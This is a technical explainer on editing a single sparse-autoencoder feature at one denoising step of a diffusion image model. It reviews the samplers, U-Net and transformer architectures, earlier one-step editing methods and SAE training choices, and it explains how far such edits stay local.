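# Editing one sparse-autoencoder feature at one denoising step: how it is done and how local the change is

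## How a diffusion model makes an image and what a sparse autoencoder adds

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture by starting with random noise, an array of random numbers, and removing the noise in anywhere from one to a thousand passes. Each pass produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much smaller network that researchers train on those activations to break them down into thousands of candidate "features", some of which correspond to things a person could name, such as a smile or a cartoon look.

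A 2024 workshop paper reported that changing one feature at one denoising pass changes the finished picture in a meaningful way. How contained this edit is depends on how the model carries information from one pass to the next, and on what "contained" means.

### The denoising loop

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. To train the network, take a clean image $x_0$, pick a time index $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

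$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ (written $\bar\alpha_t$ in some papers) is close to 1 at small $t$, where the picture is nearly intact, and close to 0 at $t = 1000$, where it is almost all noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the noise that was added.

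To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$, and the time index counts down from $T$. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The result is the input to the next step. The network's weights are the same at every step, and only the noisy image and the time index change. A layer therefore produces a separate array of activations at each step, and anyone editing them has to choose which steps to edit.

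The steps do different work. At any point one can turn the formula round and solve for an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Ho and colleagues tracked this estimate during a run and saw large-scale features appear first and details last. They also took $x_t$ from various steps and completed the image several times from each one. Completions from a late step differed only in fine detail, while completions from an early step shared only large-scale features.

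All that fresh noise is a nuisance for anyone who wants to compare two runs, because two pictures from the same starting noise drift apart by chance. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a way to do without it. Their update rule, which works on the same trained network, is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t z_t$$

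The first term is the current estimate of the clean picture. The second adds back the amount of predicted noise that belongs at the next step, and the third is fresh noise. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step removes the third term and gives the deterministic sampler DDIM. For a given prompt, the picture then depends only on $x_T$. DDIM can also skip most of the time indices, so 20 to 100 steps give about the same quality as 1,000.

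This lets us isolate the effect of an edit by running the model twice from the same $x_T$, once unchanged and once with one change at one step. The two runs are identical before that step, so every later difference comes from the edit. A noisy sampler also allows this comparison if both runs reuse the same stored noise. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, point out that the image then depends on $x_T$, the edit and the whole sequence of $z_t$, and they make most of their edits that way.

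The DDIM rule also tells us how much of a one-step change gets through to the next step. Suppose an edit shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$. The prediction sits in both remaining terms, with opposite signs, so the next image shifts by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}\right)\delta$$

where $t-1$ stands for the next index the sampler visits. The two parts nearly cancel. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and 50 evenly spaced steps, the factor in the middle of the run works out at about −0.11, so roughly a ninth of the shift survives into the next step. After that the unedited model works from a slightly different input, and the difference may grow or fade.

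Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed a sampler that avoids the cancellation by using the edited prediction in the first term only. In the same mid-run example, the factor becomes −1.06, nearly ten times larger in magnitude, but the sampler needs a second pass through the network. Haas and colleagues confirmed that this amplifies edits, but they got very similar images with the ordinary rule by increasing the edit strength.

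Papers write time $t$ in two ways. Code built on the thousand-step recipe usually counts $t$ from 999 down to 0. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) instead uses a scale from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the clean image, so its $t = 0.5$ is about 500 on the other scale. On both scales $t$ decreases during denoising, so a large $t$ is an early step.

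### Inside the network

The original recipe uses a network called a U-Net. Its first half, the down path, repeatedly shrinks the image grid while adding channels (numbers stored per grid position). Its second half, the up path, reverses this. The bottleneck sits between the two halves. Haas and colleagues use a face model that Google trained on celebrity portraits. In that model, a picture enters as 3 colour channels on a 256 by 256 grid (196,608 numbers) and reaches the bottleneck as 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid (32,768 numbers).

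Kwon and colleagues named the space of these bottleneck activations h-space and listed the properties that make it attractive for editing: homogeneity, linearity, robustness and consistency across timesteps. In practice, adding the same vector makes different faces smile, a longer vector produces a stronger smile, and adding two vectors changes two attributes. The consistency across timesteps may not extend to the raw activations, which *SCALEX* (2025) describes as noisy and highly dependent on the timestep. *SCALEX* does accept that a trained editing direction can keep its meaning from step to step.

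Skip connections also carry the output of each level of the down path directly to the matching level of the up path, bypassing the bottleneck. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists this among the reasons why it is unclear which part of a diffusion model should be called its latent space. Haas and colleagues show the effect by swapping the bottleneck activations of two portraits at every step while holding all the noise fixed. High-level content such as gender switched between the portraits, but the backgrounds stayed where they were.

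The skip connections help preserve the parts of the image that the edit doesn't change, but they also carry information about the original image past the edit. Tinaz and colleagues needed a large edit strength to move objects early in the denoising run. They suspect that the skip connections are one cause, but they did not test this by removing them.

Large text-to-image models work on a compressed version of the image, which a separately trained autoencoder (a VAE) turns back into pixels at the end. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the typical compressed size for a 256-pixel image as 32 by 32 positions with 4 channels, so each position covers an 8 by 8 block of pixels. These models also take a prompt, which a frozen language model turns into vectors. Cross-attention layers let every position in the image grid draw on those vectors. In SDXL Turbo, a fast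 version of Stable Diffusion XL, 11 blocks contain such layers (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, *One-Step is Enough*, 2024). The same blocks contain self-attention, through which every position draws on every other position, so a change at one spot can spread across the image within a single step.

Most prompted models also run the network twice per step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without its conditioning by replacing the class label, some of the time, with an empty token. At each sampling step they then compute both predictions and exaggerate the difference:

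$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

Here $c$ is the label or prompt and $w$ the guidance strength. An edit at one step can go into either of the two passes or both. If it shifts both predictions by the same $\delta$, the result shifts by $\delta$. If it goes into the prompted pass only, the result shifts by $(1+w)\delta$. Adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the empty one gives roughly $(1+2w)\delta$. At $w = 4$, the strongest guidance that Ho and Salimans tried, those factors are 1, 5 and 9. This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion XL, where adding the same feature to both passes largely cancelled its effect, so they add it in one and subtract it in the other. Edits reported at the same strength in two papers may therefore differ greatly in size.

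Newer models have mostly dropped the U-Net. Peebles and Xie showed in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) that a plain transformer can replace it, and according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), the diffusion transformer is now the backbone of advanced diffusion models. It cuts the compressed image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and runs the tokens through a stack of identical blocks. The grid never shrinks to a bottleneck, so there is no h-space in the U-Net sense. An SAE can still work in a diffusion transformer. Surkov and colleagues trained one on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell and used its features to change images, though most of their analysis concerns U-Nets. Tinaz and colleagues experimented only on U-Nets, but they expect similar concepts to appear in transformers, with less leakage.

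### The sparse autoencoder

Activations are usually hard to interpret directly because a single number in the network often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space, and that the overlap between directions is tolerable because only a few concepts are present at a time.

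If that is right, there should exist a large dictionary of directions from which one can build any given activation vector using only a few entries. An SAE is an attempt to learn that dictionary. Take an activation vector $h$ with $d$ numbers, for instance the 512 numbers at one position of the face model's bottleneck. The encoder turns it into a code $s$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $h$:

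$$s = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{act}\big)$$

$$\hat h = W_{dec}\,s + b_{pre} = b_{pre} + \sum_i s_i f_i$$

The $W$s are learned matrices, the $b$s are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The code is longer than the input, often several times longer, but most of its entries are zero. Each entry $s_i$ is the value of one feature. The matching column $f_i$ of the decoder matrix is its feature direction, the vector that an editor adds to the model's activations. The difference $h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error, which the autoencoder is trained to keep small.

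Something has to keep the code sparse, or the SAE could use every entry every time. The older method uses a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, and adds a penalty on the total size of the code (the L1 norm), so that training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The alternative, TopK, fixes the sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Tinaz et al. and Surkov et al. both chose TopK. For SDXL Turbo, Surkov et al. used a dictionary of 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, and their best SAEs used $k = 160$. The share of variance the SAE explained kept rising with $k$, so there is no natural value of $k$ at which to stop with a code that is both complete and very sparse.

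We might expect a feature to stand for one concept because the sparsity objective favors descriptions with few terms. If smiles occur independently of everything else in the training pictures, a dictionary with one entry for "smile" describes those pictures in fewer terms than one that assembles each smile from parts. But the training objective contains only reconstruction and sparsity, so things that usually occur together can end up sharing an entry. For example, one feature that Tinaz and colleagues picked out is active mostly on beach scenes where sea and sand appear together. Whatever the dictionary fails to capture stays in the reconstruction error, so they add feature directions to the original activations instead of substituting the SAE's approximation.

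In image models, researchers usually apply the same SAE separately at every grid position. This gives each feature a small map of where it is active in the picture, and an editor can add the feature in one place without adding it elsewhere.

### Four meanings of "local"

An edit is local in time if it is made at exactly one denoising step. Most h-space edits span more than one step. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes Kwon and colleagues' procedure, a window edit that adds an offset at every step from pure noise down to a chosen cut-off. Even a one-step edit affects every later step, because each of them starts from an altered image.

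An edit is local in activations if it changes few of the numbers inside the network. Changing one feature changes only one entry of the SAE's code, but nothing in the training makes the feature's direction sparse. At a single position of the face model's bottleneck, the edit can therefore alter all 512 channels. Applied at all 64 positions, it can alter all 32,768 numbers before the up path has computed anything.

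An edit is local in the image if it changes only one region. Surkov and colleagues built a tool that lets the user paint a mask and add a feature inside it. The mask limits where the feature is added, but self-attention can still spread the effect outside the mask.

Finally, an edit can be local in attributes, for example if it changes the smile but keeps the person the same. Haas and colleagues tested this with directions they had derived from labelled faces. These were not SAE features, and the edits covered all steps. They rated each picture before and after the edit with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Adding their "glasses" direction changed the glasses score by 0.32, the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. Subtracting the overlap with the other directions lowered the figures for age to 0.13 and gender to 0.07, but raised the figure for wearing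 a hat from 0.14 to 0.36.

An edit can be local in one of these senses but not in another. Tinaz and colleagues took a feature associated with a cartoon look and added it at every position of the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion v1.4. This is the smallest possible edit to the SAE code, since it changes only one feature per position. They applied each edit during one stage of the run, either early ($t$ from 1 to 0.6) or middle (0.6 to 0.2), rather than at a single step. In the early stage, the edit rearranged the whole composition and did not produce a cartoon look at any strength they tried. In the middle stage, the picture took on the cartoon look and the objects stayed where they were. The middle-stage edit was therefore local in attributes but hardly local in the image, since the style changed everywhere. Some of the difference between the stages may come from the features rather than the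 timing, because they trained a separate SAE for each stage and matched features by the similarity of their labels, so the two edits add different vectors.

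## The first edits made at a single denoising step

The one-feature, one-step claim comes from *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) reported that intervening on a single neuron of an SAE's code (one feature) at a single denoising step leads to "meaningful feature changes in model output".

Their abstract adds little to that sentence, so the reported result is only that such edits exist. In the abstract, they don't specify the diffusion model, the training images, the size of the SAE, the step they edited or the edit strength, and they describe no individual feature. They also don't say how many activations they altered, and they apply the word "single" only to the sparse code. The abstract includes no comparison with a random direction of the same length, which one would want before crediting the feature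 with the change.

That is easier to believe given earlier work. In 2023, several groups edited diffusion models without SAEs. Some applied the edit at only one step, while others repeated it over many steps.

### Asyrp and other window edits

The best-known h-space method, Kwon and colleagues' Asyrp, is a window edit. It is named after its modified sampler, the "asymmetric reverse process". The user supplies two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face", and a small network with two convolution layers learns to output a shift $\Delta h_t$ for the bottleneck activations. The training objective favours shifts that move the estimated clean picture in the direction CLIP assigns to the change from the first description to the second, and penalises other changes to the original. Training takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

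Kwon and colleagues end the editing window at the step where the estimated clean picture comes within 0.33 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. They extend the window for edits that change the picture more, such as turning a face into a Pixar character. Later work adopted this schedule. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes edits inside the same interval, and *GeoNaviDiff* still starts from it.

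When Kwon and colleagues run Asyrp with more steps than they used in training, they shrink the shift at each step so that the total stays the same. A shift trained with 40 steps becomes 25 times smaller in a run of 1,000. By the same rule, making the whole edit in one step would take a shift as large as the shifts at all the steps combined, which may well push the bottleneck into a state it never reaches in normal use.

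Haas and colleagues also edit at every step, even when they find a direction at a single step. In their simplest method, they generate many faces, save the bottleneck activations, and compute the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) separately for each step. To edit a face, they then add, for example, each step's own third component at that step. This gave them directions for pose, smile, gender and age without any labels. In a second method, they analyse a single image at a single step, and they got interesting effects by applying the resulting direction at all steps. These results help show which directions are meaningful, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one application would be enough, because if the model undoes the edit at one step, the next step applies it again.

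### One push along a Jacobian direction

The clearest early one-step edits come from two 2023 papers by Park, Kwon and colleagues, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* and the fuller *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, published a few months later. In the later paper, they describe their method as the first to edit an image by moving $x_t$, the noisy image itself, "only once at specific timestep t".

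The problem is to choose a direction in which to move it. Most small changes to a noisy picture just add more noise. Park and colleagues look for the changes to which the bottleneck responds most strongly, on the assumption that distances in h-space track meaning better than distances between noisy pixels do. The tool for this is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives

$$J = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}$$

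Each entry of the Jacobian $J$ gives the rate at which one bottleneck activation changes with one number in the noisy picture. Adding a small vector $v$ to the picture changes the bottleneck activations by about $Jv$.

1. Take a real picture and run the deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise $x_T$ that reproduces it. Denoise from there as usual and stop at the chosen step $t$.
2. Find the vector $v_1$ of length 1 that makes $\lVert Jv \rVert$ as large as possible. Then find the best vector at right angles to $v_1$, and so on.
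3. Pick one of these vectors and push $x_t$ along it.
4. Run the remaining steps without further changes.
5. Look at the finished picture to find out what the vector does.

The vectors in step 2 are the right singular vectors $v_i$ of $J$. The singular value decomposition $J = U\Lambda V^{\mathsf T}$ gives $Jv_i = \lambda_i u_i$, so pushing the picture along $v_i$ moves the bottleneck along a matching direction $u_i$, scaled by $\lambda_i$.

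With the array sizes of the face model described earlier, $J$ would have 32,768 rows and 196,608 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries, so Park and colleagues avoid working with the full matrix. Their first paper shrinks it by summing each bottleneck channel over the whole grid, which discards the information about position. Their second uses the power method, which starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly computes $Jv$, multiplies the result by $J^{\mathsf T}$, and rescales it to length 1. Each round stretches the vector most along the direction with the largest singular value, so it converges to $v_1$. Automatic differentiation can compute both products without storing $J$.

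Simply adding $\gamma v$ to the picture sometimes produced noisy results, so in the second paper Park and colleagues first pass the direction through the network:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t + v) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the edit strength. The edits look similar either way, but this version gives cleaner pictures.

On face and animal models, a single push changed attributes such as age, species and facial expression, and the kind of change depended on the step. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt also affects the Jacobian. The top three directions computed with the prompt "lion" all gave the picture lion-like attributes, even though the sampler itself ran without text guidance.

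This is good evidence that one push at one step can change a finished image in a way a person can name. A control in the first paper supports this, since the pictures degraded badly when Park and colleagues pushed along random directions instead. But the edits are presented as example pictures with attributes named by eye, so we can't tell how often a direction produces a sensible edit. Some directions were also entangled. Adding a beard turned a woman into a man, and lengthening a man's hair turned him into a woman, which the group attributes to how rarely those combinations appear in the training photographs.

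Park and colleagues change the noisy picture before it enters the network, so everything downstream can change at that step, including what the skip connections carry. An SAE edit at the bottleneck is a smaller intervention. It leaves $x_t$ and the whole down path unchanged, so the skip connections still carry unedited activations, which weaken the edit's effect.

### Crossing a boundary, or staying inside a mask

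*Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from labelled examples instead. Its method, BoundaryDiffusion, takes the latent states of pictures with and without an attribute at one step, called the mixing step, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups with a support vector machine (a standard classifier). The edit moves a new picture's latent state at right angles to that boundary, towards the side with the attribute. The diffusion model stays frozen, and no additional network is trained. *ColorwAI* (2024), a project on textile colours, describes the direction in the same way, and *ReMix* (2025) classes the method as a single-step operation that needs no extra training.

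Zhu and colleagues compare their one-step edits with Asyrp's edits over a window of steps on adding and removing smiles. They picked the displayed examples at random, so readers can compare typical results rather than only successes. Their method requires labeled examples for every attribute.

None of the methods so far does much to confine a change to one part of the picture. In a masked variant, Haas and colleagues look for the bottleneck directions that most change the noise prediction inside a chosen region, but a direction that strongly changes the mouth can also change the hair.

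LOCO Edit, the method in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024), deals with the rest of the picture explicitly. It is a true one-step edit: change $x_t$ to $x_t + \lambda v_p$, then run DDIM to the end. The Jacobian here is that of the estimated clean picture $\hat x_0$ with respect to $x_t$. Split its rows into those for pixels inside the mask and those for pixels outside. The inside rows supply a candidate direction $v$, a leading singular vector as before. The outside rows supply a set of directions $V_{out}$ that would disturb the rest of the picture, and the method removes those from the candidate:

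$$v_p = v - V_{out}V_{out}^{\mathsf T}\,v$$

The remaining direction lies approximately in the nullspace of the outside rows, so a small push along it barely changes the estimate outside the mask.

The Jacobian describes only infinitesimal pushes, so the cancellation may not hold for the finite push that a visible edit needs. The cancellation also applies only to the estimate at the edited step, and later steps can spread the change again. Still, the method shows how to build spatial containment into a direction before using it. Painting a mask for an SAE edit gives no such control over the edit's effects.

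### Why a one-step push can last, or vanish

An edit at one step can persist because each later step starts from the altered picture, and the model has no access to what the unedited picture would have been. *MagicMix* (2022) relies on this to blend two concepts in one image.

We can be more exact with the DDIM rule. Suppose the edited and unedited pictures differ by $\Delta_t$ at some step. After the next step they differ by

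$$\Delta_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;\Delta_t + c_t\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\Delta_t, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big]$$

where $c_t$ is the same factor that governs how much of a shifted noise prediction gets through, about −0.11 in the middle of a 50-step run. The first term carries the difference forward and slightly enlarges it. The second depends on how the network responds, and there are two simple cases.

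If the noise prediction doesn't change, the difference is treated entirely as picture content and grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t}$ at every step. If the noise prediction changes by exactly $\Delta_t/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, the estimated clean picture stays the same. The difference is then treated entirely as noise, so it shrinks in proportion to the noise level and is gone at the end. For a push at $t = 500$ on the original noise schedule, the difference relative to the initial push is as follows.

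| Position in the run | Push counted as content | Push counted as noise |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 480$, one step later | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| $t = 300$ | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| $t = 100$ | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| Finished picture | 3.6 | 0 |

The two cases look almost alike one step after the edit, so comparing the noisy pictures at that point won't show whether the edit will survive. Real pushes are mixtures of the two cases, and the network can also add to the change, which neither column covers.

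A toy example shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, which is black (−1) half the time and white (+1) otherwise. A perfectly trained network, run with many small DDIM steps, turns every positive $x_t$ white and every negative $x_t$ black. If $x_t$ is 0.1, a push of −0.05 leaves it positive, so the remaining steps undo the push and the pixel still ends white. A push of −0.15 makes $x_t$ negative, and the remaining steps amplify the change until the pixel is black.

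Park and colleagues observed that the edit signal is amplified over the remaining steps and can leave artefacts, mainly excessive saturation. To correct this, they compute the estimated clean picture after the push, rescale its contrast to the original level, and compute the corresponding noisy picture. They also saw some directions in Stable Diffusion produce sudden jumps as they increased the strength, and they suspect the cause is a more complicated latent space or the text conditioning. A threshold like the one in the toy example would produce similar jumps.

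Edits inside the network also lose strength at the edited step itself, because the two terms of the ordinary sampler nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues give a theorem that the remaining change is negligible, but its size depends on the number of steps. The factor of −0.11 in the middle of a 50-step run becomes about −0.005 if the model takes all 1,000 steps, because each step then changes the picture less. The same one-step edit, at the same strength, therefore starts out roughly 20 times weaker in the 1,000-step run. With Asyrp's sampler, the factor stays close to −1 in both runs. Pushing $x_t$ directly, as Park and colleagues and LOCO Edit do, avoids this loss.

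This makes it hard to judge the SAE result without knowing the sampler. A feature that seems to have no effect in a 1,000-step run might have a visible one in a 50-step run. At the extreme, a model makes the whole picture in one step, as SDXL Turbo does in the 1-step setting in which Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs. Any edit there is a one-step edit, and no later step can build on it or correct it, so a successful edit doesn't show whether its effect would last through a longer run.

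### What a sparse autoencoder adds

If one push along a direction at one step already worked in 2023, the SAE's contribution must be how it finds that direction. Asyrp needs a text description and a training run for each attribute, and BoundaryDiffusion needs labels. The Jacobian method needs none of these, but each direction it finds is specific to one picture and one step, and someone has to look at the results to learn what it does. To change straight hair to curly in ten pictures, someone would have to search each picture's directions separately.

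Park and colleagues tried to avoid this by moving a direction from one picture to another. They took the matching bottleneck direction $u$, projected it onto the leading directions at the new picture, and converted it back into a change to $x_t$. At $t = T$ this produced the same kind of edit in different pictures. At $0.6T$ it worked poorly, because the leading directions differ more between pictures by then. In their first paper they also averaged matching directions over many pictures, again at $t = T$, but in Stable Diffusion each prompt needed its own averages.

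An SAE is instead trained once, and its decoder columns give you a fixed list of directions for every picture that passes through that layer. The encoder also shows whether a feature is already active in a given picture, and where, which a Jacobian does not. Principal components are a fairer comparison because they are also reusable and unsupervised. However, they have to be orthogonal, and there can't be more of them than there are dimensions. Haas and colleagues found that they mostly control global properties such as pose and gender, and that the smile was the only direction confined to one region. They also found the components harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms. An SAE's larger dictionary has room for more specific directions, but the abstract by Ijishakin and colleagues doesn't address whether it finds better ones for a one-step edit.

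A disadvantage of the SAE is that its training objective rewards directions that help reconstruct the activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret and still have no effect when added. A Jacobian direction, by contrast, has a large local effect by construction.

There is a cheap way to check, using the Jacobian that Haas and colleagues compute for the second half of the U-Net, from the bottleneck to the noise prediction. For a feature direction $f$ and a small edit strength $\lambda$, the shift in the noise prediction is about

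$$\delta \approx \lambda\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial h_t}\,f$$

and one forward derivative gives the product without building the whole table. Features with a tiny $\delta$ at the chosen step are poor candidates. The check says nothing about what happens to the push later on, and a random direction of the same length should go through it as well. When Haas and colleagues added random directions at the bottleneck, over all steps, they got only minor changes at the strength that worked for principal components, and degraded pictures at higher strengths.

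*ELROND* (2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from a set of gradients, which mix several changes of meaning with noise, and decomposes them using principal component analysis or a TopK SAE trained on the gradients. The SAE's decoder columns then describe directions the model is sensitive to, so they are less likely to be inert.

How widely a set of features can be used depends on the SAE's training data. According to the overview in *SharedSAE* (2026), researchers have trained a separate dictionary for each block, a separate one for each combination of block and step, or a single one for all the steps of one block. *SharedSAE* itself aims for one dictionary across both blocks and steps. *CASL* (2026) adds supervision to tie the features to named concepts. Surkov and colleagues found that features learned from one-step SDXL Turbo also worked, without retraining, in four-step SDXL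 Turbo and in the many-step SDXL base model.

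## Training the autoencoder and finding the feature to edit

To get a feature worth editing, you choose which activations to decompose, collect them from many images, train the SAE, and then find the right feature among thousands. For a one-step edit, the feature direction also has to suit the activations at the step where you add it, so it matters which steps the training data came from.

### Where to read the activations

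Ijishakin and colleagues trained their SAE at the bottleneck, the traditional site for semantic edits. Most later work on U-Nets reads the update made by a single cross-attention block instead. Such a block takes an array of activations $D^{in}$ and adds something to it:

$$D^{out} = D^{in} + \mathcal{T}(D^{in}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt. Surkov and colleagues train the SAE on the block's update $\mathcal{T}$, which is its output minus its input, so that the SAE describes only what this block contributes. Training on the update rather than the output affects which directions the SAE finds. When editing, adding a feature direction to the update gives the same result as adding it to the output.

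The researchers chose blocks by switching off SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks one at a time and keeping the four that most influenced the picture. Switching off "down.2.1", the last block before the bottleneck, changed the whole composition. "up.0.1" seems to supply most of the colour and texture, and "up.0.0" adds local detail. They found it hard to say what "mid.0", the bottleneck block, does, and most edits to its features had very subtle effects.

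This is somewhat at odds with the h-space tradition of editing at the bottleneck. In *ESSI*, a paper on finding the features for a named concept, Baker (2026) also got better results at down.2.1 than at the other blocks. One possible reason is that an edit at down.2.1 can reach the up path through both the skip connections and the bottleneck, while an edit at the bottleneck has only one route. The bottleneck is still usable, since Tinaz and colleagues made all their edits there in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

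The site also limits how finely you can place an edit. At the four SDXL Turbo blocks, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 16 by 16 grid, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an 8 by 8 grid, so each position covers 64 by 64 pixels, which in a portrait can be a whole eye and some of the cheek.

In a diffusion transformer, an SAE can be trained on either a layer's update or the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, used the residual stream of FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model that can make a picture in one step. At first, more than 99% of their features were "dead", meaning almost never active. Most of the variance in the stream lies along a few dozen directions, and an SAE can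 explain over 60% of the variance while ignoring all other directions.

To reduce the share of dead features, they whitened the activations before training by rotating them onto their principal components and then rescaling each component to the same variance. The share fell below 30%. Anyone using such an SAE has to convert the feature direction back to the original coordinates before adding it to the model's activations.

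Surkov and colleagues trained their FLUX SAE on the update of layer 18 instead, but they add each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, so even an edit at a single denoising step changes many layers. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt, another diffusion transformer. They edited at the second-to-last layer because changes there strongly affect the output.

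The remaining option is to train the SAE on the text encoder, the language model that turns the prompt into vectors. Kim and Ghadiyaram did this to control what the model generates, as Tinaz and colleagues note. The text encoder runs once, before denoising starts, and every denoising step uses its output through cross-attention. Changing a feature there changes the input to all the steps, so this is normally a window edit that covers the whole run. Shabalin and colleagues make the related point that such an SAE affects the conditioning rather than the generation process, and is less likely to show the concepts that the image network itself uses.

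You could turn it into a one-step edit by supplying the edited text vectors at one step and the original vectors at all the others, but the change would still enter every cross-attention block at that step. The text vectors also have no positions on the image grid, so painting a mask wouldn't be enough to limit the edit to one region.

### How much data, and how sparse a code

For SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from 1.5 million prompts in LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written image captions. Each picture gives 256 vectors per block, one for each grid position, for a total of 384 million training vectors per block. They used a batch size of 4,096 and added a term to the training objective that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. They ended up with no dead features.

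Before moving to $k = 160$, they used $k = 10$ as a compromise between sparsity and reconstruction. With 5,120 features, raising $k$ from 10 to 20 increased the explained variance from 73.7% to 78.8% at down.2.1 and from 58.8% to 66.5% at mid.0.

High explained variance doesn't guarantee that the SAE captures what matters for the picture. Replacing a block's update with the SAE's reconstruction at $k = 10$ changed the picture by 0.26 on LPIPS for down.2.1 and 0.16 for mid.0, although the SAE explained more of the variance at down.2.1. The rest of the network depends more heavily on down.2.1, so the smaller error there does more harm. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to which block to edit.

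A larger $k$ may, however, weaken single-feature edits. If 160 features together describe one grid position, each may account for only a small part of what is there, so changing one may do little. None of these papers measured how the effect of editing a single feature depends on $k$.

Shabalin and colleagues tested ITDA as an alternative to training an SAE. ITDA builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors, adding those that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. In tests with a language model, ITDA features were about as easy to describe as SAE features. On inspection, though, ITDA features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while SAE features stood for more concrete things such as hats and faces, which favours the SAE for editing objects.

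### One dictionary per step, or one for the whole run

The same network produces quite different activations from near-pure noise than from an almost finished picture. Tinaz and colleagues therefore train a separate SAE for each combination of block, time and pass (with or without the prompt). They cover three blocks and three times ($t = 1$, 0.5 and 0), and use 200,000 prompts for each SAE. On one graphics card, training takes about 20 minutes for a bottleneck SAE and about an hour for an SAE on either of the other blocks.

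The share of variance the SAEs explain changes over the denoising run. At $k = 20$ and with the prompt, the SAE for the down-path block explains 60.5% of the variance at the start of the run but only 45.1% in the middle. At the bottleneck the drop is smaller, from 63.3% to 57.0%.

The drawback is that a feature number identifies a feature only within its own SAE. Feature 524 at $t = 0.5$, which represents beach scenes, does not automatically correspond to any feature at $t = 1$. Covering all 50 steps of a run would also require 50 SAEs per block. Tinaz and colleagues instead use their $t = 0.5$ SAE for edits between 0.6 and 0.2.

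The simplest way to share one dictionary across denoising steps is to ignore the timestep. For *SAeUron*, a method for removing unwanted concepts, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained a single SAE on one block's activations pooled from all 50 steps. The SAE also worked in runs of 100 steps.

Huang and colleagues add information about time. Before encoding an activation vector $x$, they adjust it with a scale and a shift that depend on the step:

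$$x_{mod} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

They initialise both from the part of the diffusion transformer that already does something similar. This reduced the average error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 (about 17%) and raised the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture also helped by itself, and the cosine similarity then rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. An SAE that isn't given the timestep therefore does nearly as well.

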